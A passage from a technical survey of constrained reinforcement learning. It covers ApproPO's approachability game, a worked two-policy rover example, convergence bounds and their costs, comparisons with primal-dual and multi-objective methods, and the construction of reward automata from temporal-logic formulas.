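$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathbf x,\mathcal C)=\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \lambda\cdot\mathbf x,\qquad \Lambda=\{\lambda\in\mathcal C^\circ:\|\lambda\|\le1\}.$$

To see why, let $\mathbf p$ be the point of $\mathcal C$ closest to $\mathbf x$. Any $\lambda$ in $\Lambda$ has $\lambda\cdot\mathbf p\le0$, so $\lambda\cdot\mathbf x\le\lambda\cdot(\mathbf x-\mathbf p)\le\|\mathbf x-\mathbf p\|$. If $\mathbf x$ is outside the cone, the unit vector pointing from $\mathbf p$ to $\mathbf x$ belongs to $\Lambda$ and attains this bound. If $\mathbf x$ is inside, zero weights give the correct distance of 0. For example, a policy that misses the return limit by 0.03 and the crash limit by 0.04 is at distance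 0.05, with maximising weights $(0.6, 0.8)$. If it missed only the return limit, all the weight would go on that limit.

### A game between weights and policies

The closest mixed policy $\mu$ is now the solution of

$$\min_{\mu}\ \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \lambda\cdot\bar{\mathbf z}(\mu).$$

This is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a mixed policy and the other chooses weights that maximize the policy's weighted violation. By the minimax theorem, if both play optimally, the outcome is the same whichever player moves first. ApproPO solves the game by playing it repeatedly, using online gradient descent to choose the weights and reinforcement learning to choose the policies.

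The policy player's task is one that existing software can handle. For fixed $\lambda$, let the reward at each step be $r_i=-\lambda\cdot\mathbf z_i$. The expected return of a policy is then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i\gamma^i(-\lambda\cdot\mathbf z_i)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]=-\lambda\cdot\bar{\mathbf z}(\pi),$$

so maximising this return minimises the weighted violation. Since the score of a lottery is the average of its components' scores, some single policy is always among the best replies. Any algorithm that returns a nearly optimal policy for a given reward can therefore act as the best-response oracle.

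ApproPO starts with some weights $\lambda_1$ in $\Lambda$ and repeats three steps for $T$ rounds:

1. Train a policy $\pi_t$ by ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $-\lambda_t\cdot\mathbf z$.
2. Run $\pi_t$ for several episodes and average the measurements to get an estimate $\hat{\mathbf z}_t$ of $\bar{\mathbf z}(\pi_t)$.
3. Set $\lambda_{t+1}$ to the point of $\Lambda$ closest to $\lambda_t+\eta\,\hat{\mathbf z}_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

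It returns the mixed policy $\bar\mu$ that draws each of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ with probability $1/T$.

The third step only requires finding the point in the target set closest to $\lambda_t+\eta\hat{\mathbf z}_t$, which is usually easy to compute. Subtracting that point from $\lambda_t+\eta\hat{\mathbf z}_t$ gives the projection onto the polar cone. If the result is longer than 1, dividing it by its length brings it into $\Lambda$. For the rover, this means replacing negative weights with zero, then scaling the vector down to length 1 if it is longer.

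### Two policies worked by hand

Suppose the rover has only two policies. The careful one has a return of −0.20 and crashes in 10% of episodes. The fast one has a return of −0.10 and crashes in 40%. Under the limits above, the excess vectors are $(0.03,-0.10)$ for the careful policy and $(-0.07,0.20)$ for the fast one. Each vector has one positive entry, so neither policy meets both limits on its own.

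Let the weights start at $(1,0)$, so only the return matters, and let the step size be 1. A policy's score is its return under the current weights, $-\lambda\cdot\mathbf x$, and we choose the policy with the higher score.

| Round | Weights on return and crashes | Careful score | Fast score | Choice | Crash rate of the mixture so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | −0.0300 | 0.0700 | fast | 0.400 |
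| 2 | (0.93, 0.20) | −0.0079 | 0.0251 | fast | 0.400 |
| 3 | (0.86, 0.40) | 0.0142 | −0.0198 | careful | 0.300 |
| 4 | (0.89, 0.30) | 0.0033 | 0.0023 | careful | 0.250 |
| 5 | (0.92, 0.20) | −0.0076 | 0.0244 | fast | 0.280 |
| 6 | (0.85, 0.40) | 0.0145 | −0.0205 | careful | 0.250 |
| 7 | (0.88, 0.30) | 0.0036 | 0.0016 | careful | 0.229 |
| 8 | (0.91, 0.20) | −0.0073 | 0.0237 | fast | 0.250 |
| 9 | (0.84, 0.40) | 0.0148 | −0.0212 | careful | 0.233 |
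| 10 | (0.87, 0.30) | 0.0039 | 0.0009 | careful | 0.220 |

Each fast round adds 0.20 to the weight on crashes, and each careful round subtracts 0.10. The fast policy scores higher whenever the crash weight is less than a third of the return weight. After the early rounds, the choices settle into the pattern fast, careful, careful.

After ten rounds the mixture contains the fast policy four times and the careful one six times. Its return of −0.16 is within the limit, but its crash rate of 0.22 is slightly too high. After 100 rounds the crash rate is 0.202. Each later repetition of the pattern averages exactly 0.20, with a return of about −0.167. Just after rounds 100 and 200, one extra careful round offsets the surplus from the start. The mixtures that satisfy both limits use the fast policy between 30% and 33.3% of the time, so the algorithm approaches the edge of the permitted range. A designer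 who wants a margin has to set stricter limits.

The weights record past violations. As long as the projection changes nothing, each weight equals its starting value plus the total excess so far. In round 11 the crash weight is 0.20, so the average excess over ten rounds is $0.20/10=0.02$. The crash weight never rises above 0.40 in this example, so the crash rate after $T$ rounds is at most $0.20+0.40/T$.

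Blackwell's original strategy is even quicker here. After one fast round, the average breaks only the crash limit, so the strategy picks the careful policy. The same happens after the second round. After the third, the average is $(-0.003,0)$, which is inside the target set. Gradient descent took longer because it first needed two fast rounds to balance its initial weight of 1 on the return.

In every round, the newest policy is either always fast or always careful, and either one breaks a limit. Training one more policy on the average weights also produces a policy that breaks a limit. Only picking a policy at random from all the rounds comes close to the target set.

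### The guarantee and its cost

The practical algorithm makes two kinds of error. The policy from the reinforcement learning step may fall short of the best return by up to $\varepsilon_0$, and the estimated measurement vector may be off by up to $\varepsilon_1$. Suppose that $\mathcal C$ is a convex cone and that the measurement vector at each step has length at most $B$. The main theorem of Miryoosefi and colleagues states that after $T$ rounds with step size $\eta=1/(G\sqrt T)$, where $G=\frac{B}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_1$,

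$$\mathrm{dist}(\bar{\mathbf z}(\bar\mu),\mathcal C)\;\le\;\min_\mu\,\mathrm{dist}(\bar{\mathbf z}(\mu),\mathcal C)\;+\;\frac{G}{\sqrt T}\;+\;\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1 .$$

The minimum on the right is zero if any mixed policy meets the constraint. The second term shrinks with more rounds, but the last two do not. If training stops 0.02 short of the best return and the estimates are off by 0.01, the theorem allows an error of 0.04 however long the algorithm runs.

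The proof combines the two players' guarantees. Write $v$ for the smallest achievable distance. The distance of the final mixture is the highest score that any fixed weight vector gives to the average of the true measurements. Replacing these with the estimates costs at most $\varepsilon_1$. By the definition of regret, the best fixed weights score at most $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$ more than the weights that gradient descent actually used:

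$$\mathrm{dist}(\bar{\mathbf z}(\bar\mu),\mathcal C)\;\le\;\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\lambda\cdot\hat{\mathbf z}_t+\varepsilon_1\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\lambda_t\cdot\hat{\mathbf z}_t+\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T}+\varepsilon_1 .$$

In each round, the closest mixed policy scores at most $v$ against $\lambda_t$. The trained policy is at most $\varepsilon_0$ worse, and estimation adds at most $\varepsilon_1$, so $\lambda_t\cdot\hat{\mathbf z}_t\le v+\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1$. Substituting this bound and the regret bound $G\sqrt T$ completes the argument.

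The published proof incorrectly takes the largest distance between two points of $\Lambda$ to be 1. For the rover's two limits, the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are $\sqrt2$ apart. The stated bound still holds if the weights start at zero, because the analysis of gradient descent uses only the distance from the starting point to the best weights. From an arbitrary start, the same calculation gives up to $1.5\,G/\sqrt T$ for the rover's limits and up to $2.5\,G/\sqrt T$ for a general cone.

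Even with the smaller constant, the worst case requires a lot of computation. If measurements have length at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted sum can have length up to $1/(1-0.99)=100$. Ignoring the oracle errors, an error of 0.05 requires $100/\sqrt T\le0.05$, so $\sqrt T\ge2{,}000$ and $T$ must be at least 4 million rounds, each of which includes a complete run of reinforcement learning.

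This figure comes from assuming that large measurements occur at every step and all point the same way. A crash happens at most once in an episode, so the rover's vectors are much shorter. In the two-policy example, the longer excess vector has length 0.21, and replacing 100 with that length gives 18 rounds. The theorem's step size for 18 rounds is about 1.1, close to the value used in the table. Miryoosefi and colleagues needed about 8,000 steps in the environment to satisfy the rover's limits, far fewer than the worst-case number of complete training runs. The bound is more useful as proof that the error vanishes than as a forecast of training time.

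*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) uses a similar game for constrained MDPs. In each round, it computes the value of the current mixed policy against the worst possible weights and the value of a best response to the average weights. The value of the game lies between these two, so the designer can stop training once the gap is below a chosen tolerance.

### Better constants and fewer settings

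To set the theorem's step size, the designer must know $T$ and a bound on the measurements in advance. Lee and colleagues derive regret-minimising algorithms that avoid this requirement by running gradient descent with a constant step size of 1 and no limit on the length of the weight vector. The error is still proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. The idea is plausible for ApproPO too, because doubling all the weights doubles every policy's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the weights start at zero and have no maximum length, changing the step size only rescales them, so the sequence of policies stays the same.

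With $d$ separate limits on costs between 0 and 1, the error bound can also grow like $\sqrt d$, because the length of the measurement vector can grow at that rate. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) removes this factor by measuring the error as the largest single violation instead of the Euclidean distance. For 100 limits, this makes the bound ten times smaller, up to logarithmic factors, so the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given error falls by a factor of 100. The gain does not carry over to a requirement such as near-uniform visits, which is itself a limit on a Euclidean distance.

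### Target sets that are not cones

Near-uniform visits define a ball around the uniform distribution, and a ball is not a cone. Miryoosefi and colleagues handle any closed and bounded convex set by a construction they take from Abernethy and colleagues. They append the same constant $\kappa>0$ to every vector in $\mathcal C$ and draw rays from the origin through all the resulting points:

$$\tilde{\mathcal C}=\{\alpha\,(\mathbf x,\kappa):\mathbf x\in\mathcal C,\ \alpha\ge0\}.$$

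These rays form a cone, and its slice at height $\kappa$ is a copy of the original set. The agent's measurement vector gets an extra entry equal to $(1-\gamma)\kappa$ at every step, so the discounted sum of that entry is $\kappa$ for every policy. ApproPO then runs on the longer vectors without any other change.

In an implementation, this sum is $\kappa$ only if the agent keeps recording the extra entry after an episode ends. If recording stopped with the episode, the sum would depend on the episode's length, and the reward would favour crashing early or driving in circles. Adding the missing remainder at the last step fixes this.

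Distances to the cone are slightly shorter than distances to the set, because the nearest point of the cone may lie at a different height. A comparison of similar triangles bounds the difference. If $R$ is the length of the longest vector in $\mathcal C$ and $\kappa=R/\sqrt{2\delta}$, the true distance is at most $1+\delta$ times the distance to the cone. A tall, narrow cone distorts little, but the longer vectors slow down the learning of the weights. The published bound for general sets is

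$$(1+\delta)\Big(\min_\mu\mathrm{dist}(\bar{\mathbf z}(\mu),\mathcal C)+\Big(\frac{B+\kappa}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_1\Big)\frac1{\sqrt T}+\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1\Big).$$

For $R=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\kappa$ is about 7.1, and the earlier requirement of 4 million rounds grows to about 266 million. Most of this increase comes from looseness in the bound. The extra entry sums to $\kappa$, not $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction can be replaced by $\frac{B}{1-\gamma}+\kappa$. The requirement is then about 4.7 million rounds, so lifting adds little to it.

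Shimkin (2015), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, avoids the extra dimension altogether. He uses the support function $h_S(w)=\max_{s\in S}w\cdot s$, the highest score that weights $w$ give to any acceptable vector. For any closed convex set,

$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathbf x,S)=\max_{\|w\|\le1}\big(w\cdot\mathbf x-h_S(w)\big).$$

If $S$ is the ball of radius 0.12 around the uniform distribution $\mathbf q$, then $h_S(w)=w\cdot\mathbf q+0.12\|w\|$, and the formula gives the correct distance, $\|\mathbf x-\mathbf q\|-0.12$, for a point $\mathbf x$ outside the ball. The term $h_S(w)$ is the same for every policy, so the reward in the reinforcement learning step would still be $-w\cdot\mathbf z$. Only the weight update would change. After each round, the weights would move by $\eta(\hat{\mathbf z}_t-\mathbf y_t)$, where $\mathbf y_t$ is the point of $S$ with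 the highest score under the current weights.

### When no policy meets the constraint

The same game can show that a constraint is impossible to satisfy. If a mixed policy's expected measurement vector lies in the target cone, its weighted violation is zero or less for every weight vector $\lambda$ in the polar cone. At least one policy in the mixture must then have a return of zero or more under the reward $-\lambda\cdot\mathbf z$. A single $\lambda$ in the polar cone under which every policy has a negative return therefore proves that no mixed policy can satisfy the constraint.

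Suppose the designer lowers the crash limit from 0.20 to 0.10. The excess vectors become $(0.03,0)$ for the careful policy and $(-0.07,0.30)$ for the fast one. With weights $(0.9,0.4)$, the returns are −0.027 and −0.057. Both are negative, so no lottery over the two policies can satisfy the limits.

Miryoosefi and colleagues use this test in a second version of ApproPO. Each round needs only a policy whose return is at least $-\varepsilon_0$ whenever a policy with a non-negative return exists. If the estimated return falls below $-(\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1)$, the algorithm stops and reports that the problem is infeasible. Otherwise it returns a mixed policy with the same bound as before, without the term for the smallest achievable distance. If reinforcement learning falls short by more than the assumed $\varepsilon_0$, the algorithm may reject a constraint that some policy could meet.

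The first version instead approaches the mixture closest to the target set. With the lowered crash limit, that mixture uses the fast policy 3% of the time. Its return is −0.197 and its crash rate is 0.109, so it breaks both limits, whereas the careful policy alone would break only one. The closest mixture also depends on the units of measurement. If the designer multiplies all rewards and the return limit by ten, missing the return limit counts ten times as much in the distance, and the closest mixture uses the fast policy about 28% of the time and crashes in 18% of episodes. If one limit matters more than another, the designer should scale the measurements to reflect that, or choose the version that reports infeasibility and decide which limit to relax.

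## Running approachability-based training

ApproPO's convergence theorem assumes that every round produces a nearly optimal policy, which nobody can verify while a neural network is still learning. The version that only tests feasibility needs just a good enough policy in each round. Miryoosefi and colleagues used this version in their experiments for simplicity. They also describe several shortcuts that reduce training.

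### When to stop training a policy

In the feasibility version, a round can end as soon as the learner has a policy whose return under the current reward, $-\lambda_t\cdot\mathbf z$, is roughly zero or higher. Miryoosefi and colleagues call the component that finds such a policy a positive-response oracle. Any reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy gradually can serve as this oracle. The program stops training when the average return over the last $n$ episodes exceeds $-\varepsilon$, for a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. It uses the average measurement vector over the same episodes as the estimate $\hat{\mathbf z}_t$, so it doesn't need a separate evaluation.

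A small $n$ makes the estimate noisy. If a policy crashes in 20% of episodes, the crash rate measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.04. Over 1,000 episodes the standard error falls to 0.013, but each round takes longer.

The stopping rule adds two errors. The policy keeps changing during the $n$ episodes, so the average describes a series of policies rather than the last one. If the difference matters, Miryoosefi and colleagues suggest returning a mixture of the policies from those episodes. Training also stops the first time the average looks good enough, so it is more likely to stop after a run of lucky episodes. A designer can detect both errors by running the final mixed policy on fresh episodes.

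The outer loop needs a stopping rule too, because the number of rounds given by the theorem is usually far too high. Miryoosefi and colleagues stop the loop when the running average of the estimated vectors comes within a small distance of the target set.

### Reusing earlier policies

The program keeps a cache of every policy it has trained, along with each policy's estimated measurement vector. At the start of a round, it multiplies the stored vectors by the new weights to get every old policy's return under the new reward without running the policies again. If one of these returns is at least $-\varepsilon$, the round uses that policy and skips training. Otherwise, training starts from the stored policy with the highest return.

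Once some mixture of the cached policies meets the constraint, no more policies need to be trained. For any weights, at least one policy in that mixture has a return of zero or more, so every later round can reuse a cached policy and only requires arithmetic on short vectors. In the earlier example, training ends as soon as the cache contains both the careful and the fast policy.

The drawback is that estimation errors persist. If the cached estimate of a policy's crash rate is too low, every reuse repeats the error, and extra rounds do not average it away.

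### Maximising a reward, and false reports of infeasibility

A designer who wants the highest reward within the limits can run a binary search over the reward threshold. If the rover's best return lies between −0.30 and −0.10, solving five feasibility problems locates it to within 0.01. These problems differ only in their limits and use the same measurements, so they can share one cache.

Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a search can get both the reward and the constraint right to within $\varepsilon$ by solving only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ problems, each to an accuracy of $\varepsilon/6$. The tighter accuracy still matters in practice, because it multiplies the number of samples by 36 where that number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

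Binary search depends on correct reports of infeasibility, which are hard to guarantee. A constraint is infeasible if every policy has a negative return under some permitted weights. In practice, the program reports infeasibility when training fails to reach a non-negative return in the time allowed, which can also happen because of poor exploration or too small a network. Miryoosefi and colleagues therefore call such a problem "empirically infeasible". One false report during a binary search rules out all higher thresholds, so the search finishes without an error but returns a reward that is too low.

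A designer can check a report of infeasibility by saving the weights from the failed round and retraining on the same reward with a new random seed or a different algorithm. If any policy earns a non-negative return, the report was unfounded, although other weights may still show that the constraint is infeasible.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can cause the opposite error. In the two-policy example with the crash limit lowered to 0.10, no mixture meets both limits, but the closest one is only 0.028 from the target set. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, at least one of the two policies passes the test under any weights, so the program never reports a problem and the running average levels off outside the target set.

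### The rover experiment

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO against RCPO, the method of Tessler and colleagues, on the rover grid with 5% random actions. Both methods trained small neural networks using advantage actor-critic (A2C) with the same settings. RCPO maximised reward under the crash limit of 0.2, while ApproPO had to meet that limit and the return threshold of −0.17. A second version of ApproPO also had to meet the near-uniform visit requirement, with its maximum distance of 0.12.

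Over 25 runs, both versions of ApproPO met the crash limit and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after about 8,000 environment steps. The second version also spread its visits more evenly, which RCPO cannot enforce.

The test shows that the method works with neural networks and can handle a constraint on distance. It is weaker evidence of how well ApproPO finds a good reward unaided, because Miryoosefi and colleagues set the threshold of −0.17 slightly below RCPO's final reward. A designer without such a baseline would need the binary search, which the experiment did not include. The 8,000 steps also exclude those used for tuning, and the results reported for each method use the best of several learning rates for the weights.

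The problem is also tiny, with a grid of 64 cells, so a linear program could solve the version with two limits exactly if the transition probabilities were known. One reviewer of the paper by Miryoosefi and colleagues called the experiments "a bit limited", with one small domain and one baseline. The reviewer also considered the method more of a theoretical proposition, because it needs a lot of computation and a mixed policy is inconvenient to deploy.

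Another reviewer doubted that giving both methods the same amount of experience was a fair comparison. RCPO takes one gradient step per transition, and the reviewer suspected that ApproPO does much more computation on the same data. The submission did not report running time or memory. The rebuttal satisfied the first reviewer on running time, and according to the published paper, nearly all the time goes into ordinary reinforcement learning. The weight vector has 2 or 66 entries, while each policy network has 8,704 parameters. The paper still gives no timings. This omission matters most in simulation, where steps are easy to collect and computing time is the main constraint. On a physical robot, the number of steps is usually the tighter limit.

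### Why the last policy may never settle

RCPO is a primal–dual method, which means that it adjusts the policy and the penalty for breaking a limit at the same time. For the crash limit, it works with the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,w)=V(\pi)-w\,\big(C(\pi)-0.2\big),$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the crash probability and $w\ge0$ is the penalty. Gradient steps change the policy to increase $L$. Meanwhile, $w$ rises when crashes exceed the limit and falls when they are below it, but more slowly than the policy changes. The penalty does the same job as ApproPO's weights. The main practical difference is that RCPO keeps a single policy and never trains it to completion for a fixed penalty.

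That single policy may keep swinging from one behaviour to another. Take the careful policy (return −0.20, crash probability 0.1) and the fast policy (−0.10 and 0.4) from the earlier example. If the rover picks the fast policy with probability $p$, then

$$L=-0.20+0.10\,p-w\,(0.3\,p-0.1).$$

Gradient steps change $p$ in proportion to $0.1-0.3w$, and $w$ in proportion to $0.3p-0.1$. Both changes are zero at $p=w=\tfrac13$, which is the best solution. If $p$ and $w$ start slightly away from this point and share a step size, they circle it forever when the steps are very small and spiral outwards when the steps are larger.

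If $w$ moves much more slowly than $p$, the policy reaches "always fast" while $w$ is below one third and returns to "always careful" some time after $w$ rises above one third. The crash probability of the latest policy then alternates between 0.4 and 0.1. Over a full cycle, $p$ averages one third and the crash probability averages exactly 0.2.

Many actor-critic algorithms add a bonus for random behaviour, which can damp these swings. Moskovitz and colleagues' ReLOAD algorithm instead modifies the gradient steps so that the last policy converges. ApproPO avoids the problem by returning the average over all rounds, and its theorem covers only that average.

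The designer has to store the policies and draw one per episode rather than average their networks' parameters, because the averaged network can behave unlike any of the originals. In a small environment, a single randomised policy can replace the stored policies. In each state, it picks each action with the same discounted frequency as the mixture. It has the same expected measurements as the mixture if these depend only on the current state and action.

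### Storing fewer policies

Storage becomes a problem when each policy is a large network. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that methods like ApproPO need dozens to hundreds of networks even on simple tasks. After adding each new policy, their alternative recalculates the probabilities of all stored policies to bring the average as close as possible to the current target point, then deletes every policy with zero probability.

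With $m$ measurements, this method keeps at most $m+1$ policies. Cai and colleagues prove that no method limited to mixing deterministic policies can guarantee fewer. The rover would need at most three policies for its two limits, but up to 67 with the visit requirement. The distance to the target set shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, the same rate as for ApproPO.

They compared the two methods on a navigation task in which the agent had to reach a goal in at most 11 steps on average, with at most 0.5 of those steps in a risky region. One route takes 12 steps and avoids the region, and another takes 10 steps, one of them inside it. No deterministic policy meets both limits, but choosing between the two routes with a fair coin toss meets both exactly. In 50 runs with A2C, the new method came closer to the target set than ApproPO while storing about two policies. ApproPO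 stored many more, even with its cache. But with a simpler learning algorithm, the new method stalled for about 100 rounds before it found a policy that improved the mixture.

### Counting the episodes needed for exploration

ApproPO's theorem bounds the number of rounds but not the number of episodes in each training run. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) includes exploration in its bound. Its algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from experience and plans with these estimates, giving a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. It updates the weights after every episode instead of after a complete training run.

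Consider an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $d$ measurements, each between 0 and 1. If the constraint is achievable, the distance from the average measurement vector to the target set after $K$ episodes is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min\{d,S\}\,d\,H^3SA}{K}}.$$

No algorithm can improve the bound's dependence on $S$, $A$, $H$ and $K$ by more than logarithmic factors, though its dependence on $d$ may be looser than necessary. If the constraint is not achievable, the algorithm approaches the smallest achievable distance with the same settings.

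For a rover with 64 cells, four actions, 300 steps and two measurements, reaching an error of 0.05 would take about 11 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. As with ApproPO's own bound, most of that figure comes from worst-case assumptions about the size of the measurements. The formula is more useful for comparison. For example, doubling the episode length multiplies the required number of episodes by eight.

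Yu and colleagues also compare their bound with those for constrained MDPs. The number of episodes grows with $S$ and $H^3$ for their algorithm and with $S^2$ and $H^5$ for UCPD, a primal–dual method, though they caution that the papers use different set-ups. The assumptions also differ. Primal–dual analyses typically require a policy that stays strictly within every limit. When Yu and colleagues also maximise a reward, they require the target set and the set of achievable vectors to overlap rather than just touch, and their reward bound weakens as the overlap gets thinner.

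Their bound applies to the average over all training episodes, so good episodes can offset bad ones. Limiting violations during training takes other methods.

Miryoosefi and Jin separate exploration from the constraint. Their agent first explores without any reward, until it has enough data to plan well for any weights. Each later round reuses this data and needs only one new episode, to measure the latest policy. In the worst case this takes $H$ times as many episodes as the algorithm of Yu and colleagues. However, any better exploration method can be used directly, and a designer who changes the target set does not have to repeat the exploration. Miryoosefi and Jin also cover environments with very many states, provided that transitions and rewards are linear in $k$ known features. In these environments the number of episodes grows with $k^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of the number of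 states.

### Planners that are only right to within a factor

All these bounds assume that the learner or planner can get close to the best return. For some hard combinatorial problems, the known efficient algorithms only guarantee a result within some factor of the optimum, such as a delivery tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber and Massalha, 2025) studies this situation in repeated games without states.

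When all losses are non-negative and lower is always better, a player whose algorithm is within a factor $\alpha$ of the optimum can approach outcomes at least as good as $\alpha$ times some point in the original target set. With $\alpha=1.5$, a cost limit of 0.2 becomes 0.3. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, but $T$ rounds take on the order of $T^2$ calls to the approximation algorithm. This guarantee does not suit a requirement such as near-uniform visits, where lower is not always better.

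### Opponents and runs that never end

ApproPO assumes fixed transition probabilities and episodes that restart. A building's heating system meets neither assumption, because it runs continuously and the weather and occupants can change at any time. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) models such influences as an opponent who may act in any way. The agent must bring the average measurement vector of a single unending run into the target set, whatever the opponent does. For individual runs, this guarantee is stronger than ApproPO's, which concerns an average over many episodes.

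The guarantee from approachability-based training applies only to long-run averages. In one published example, a device has a heater that pushes the temperature above the desired range and a cooler that pushes it below. By heating when the average so far is too low and cooling when it is too high, the device can keep the long-run average inside the range, even though the temperature itself may never be in it.

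Mannor and Shimkin give two main algorithms. One trains a separate learner for each of many fixed weight vectors and switches between them, while the other holds a single weight vector fixed long enough to learn before moving to the next. Both require a state that the system keeps returning to within a bounded expected time, whatever the agent and the opponent do. A rover that can wreck itself doesn't meet this condition unless someone resets it.

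In a large system, returns to a particular state can be rare. Kalathil, Borkar and Jain (2014) argue in *Approachability in Stackelberg Stochastic Games with Vector Costs* that waiting for these returns slows convergence and makes costs fluctuate, and that running many learners in parallel may be impractical. Their algorithm instead updates the weights at every step. It learns against a simulated worst-case opponent and uses the real opponent's actions only to update the running average.

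Kalathil and colleagues prove that this average converges to any approachable convex target set with probability 1. In their model, the agent always moves first and the opponent sees the move, a setup they concede is much more restrictive. They also assume the system can get from any state to any other whatever fixed strategies the two players use, which again rules out a fatal crash.

With continuous states such as temperatures, the probability of returning to exactly the same state is typically zero. *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2025, revised 2026) therefore updates the weights when the system returns to a region of states after a minimum number of steps. A single actor-critic learner replaces the parallel learners of Mannor and Shimkin. The guarantee is weaker than exact convergence, because it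 only limits the final distance to the target set to at most the sum of four errors. These errors come from imperfect training, the limits of the policy class, weights that lag behind the running average, and differences between the start and end of each cycle.

Misra and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 50 m² room with a heat pump. Every 15 minutes the controller chose among ten combinations of heating, ventilation and humidity control, while an adversary shifted the outdoor temperature and the occupancy. The table gives averages over 12 runs of 180 days. The comfort and humidity figures are average violations of the permitted bands, and the distance combines all three quantities after rescaling.

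| Method | Distance to target set | Comfort (limit 0.5 K) | Humidity (limit 0.03) | Cost (limit €0.20 per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.524 | 0.029 | 0.207 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.116 | 0.612 | 0.020 | 0.195 |
| Mannor and Shimkin, 15 learners | 0.209 | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.209 |
| Primal–dual constrained MDP | 0.316 | 0.804 | 0.012 | 0.201 |
| Thermostat | 3.208 | 0.003 | 0.190 | 0.115 |

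The new method came closest but still slightly exceeded the comfort and cost limits. Its lead over fixed equal weights is about two standard errors. The 15 learners had to split the same amount of experience among them, which helps explain their poor result.

The primal–dual method maximised comfort subject to the other two limits. Fixed weights met both limits with better average comfort, so the primal–dual method had evidently not found the best policy in the time available. The comparison may favour the new method, because all the learning methods used its features and step sizes.

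In another test, the operator switched to stricter comfort and humidity limits and a larger budget on day 120. The weights adapted without retuning, and the distance to the new target set fell before levelling off above zero. The method needs a well-chosen amount of random exploration. Most runs with too little exploration failed to reach the target set, while too much left the controller's actions too random to reach it.

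## Turning a formula into a reward with an automaton

A target set comes with measurements that can be weighted to give a reward, but a formula does not. The rover's current cell also does not show whether it has already visited site A. Logically constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), an algorithm by Hasanbeig and colleagues, runs an automaton alongside the rover to keep track of such visits and provide the reward. LCRL learns the policy with ordinary Q-learning.

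### Automata that accept infinite runs

An automaton reads a run one label at a time and moves between a finite number of states. For $\Diamond(a \wedge \Diamond b)$, "visit A and then B", it starts in $q_1$, moves to $q_2$ when the rover reaches A, moves to $q_3$ when the rover then reaches B, and stays there. An infinite run has no last state to check, so a Büchi automaton accepts a run if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. In this example, the only accepting state is $q_3$. A generalised Büchi automaton has several accepting sets, $F_1,\dots,F_f$, and a run must visit each set infinitely often. This suits a patrol, with one set for each site.

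Many translations produce a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several next states for the same label. It accepts a run if at least one series of choices succeeds, but the right choice may depend on later events that an agent in a random environment can't foresee. Suppose the wind is about to carry the rover to A or B with equal probability, and the automaton for "A or B comes next" branches beforehand into one state that accepts only A and another that accepts only B. Every run satisfies the formula, but the agent picks the right branch only half the time, so a learner that uses this automaton would find a satisfaction probability of 0.5 instead of 1.

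Earlier methods removed all choice by using a deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs $(G_i, B_i)$. A run is accepted if, for at least one pair, it visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often. The Rabin-based method that Hasanbeig and colleagues used for comparison needs a separate reward function for each pair.

Rabin automata can also be very large. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) compares worst-case sizes for formulas of length $n$ with no "until" inside an "always" (counting "eventually" as a separate operator). A Rabin automaton can need $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states, while a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) needs only $2^{O(n)}$. For $n=5$, ignoring constants, that is about 4.3 billion states against 32. For other formulas, the two automata have about the same worst-case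 size.

An LDBA has an initial part and an accepting part. All accepting states are in the accepting part, and a run that enters it cannot return to the initial part. In the translation that LCRL uses, the label alone determines the next state within each part, so the only choice is when to jump from the initial part to the accepting part and which state to jump to.

The formula $\Diamond\Box\mathit{dock}$ means "from some step on, stay at the dock". The automaton can stay in its initial state $q_0$ whatever the rover does, or jump to the accepting state $q_1$. The jump amounts to a prediction that the rover will stay at the dock from then on. If the rover leaves after the jump, the automaton moves to a dead state. No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise this formula, because no finite part of a run shows that the rover will never leave the dock again.

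The rover can delay this guess until it has docked, so it loses nothing by having to choose. Other LDBAs can force an agent to guess too early. Hasanbeig and colleagues warn that some constructions produce automata unsuitable for calculating probabilities in an MDP. They use a translation that Salomon Sickert and colleagues published in 2016.

### The product MDP

The learner has to know where the rover is and how far it has got with the formula. Each state of the product MDP therefore pairs an environment state $s$ with an automaton state $q$. For an ordinary action $a$, the transition probabilities are

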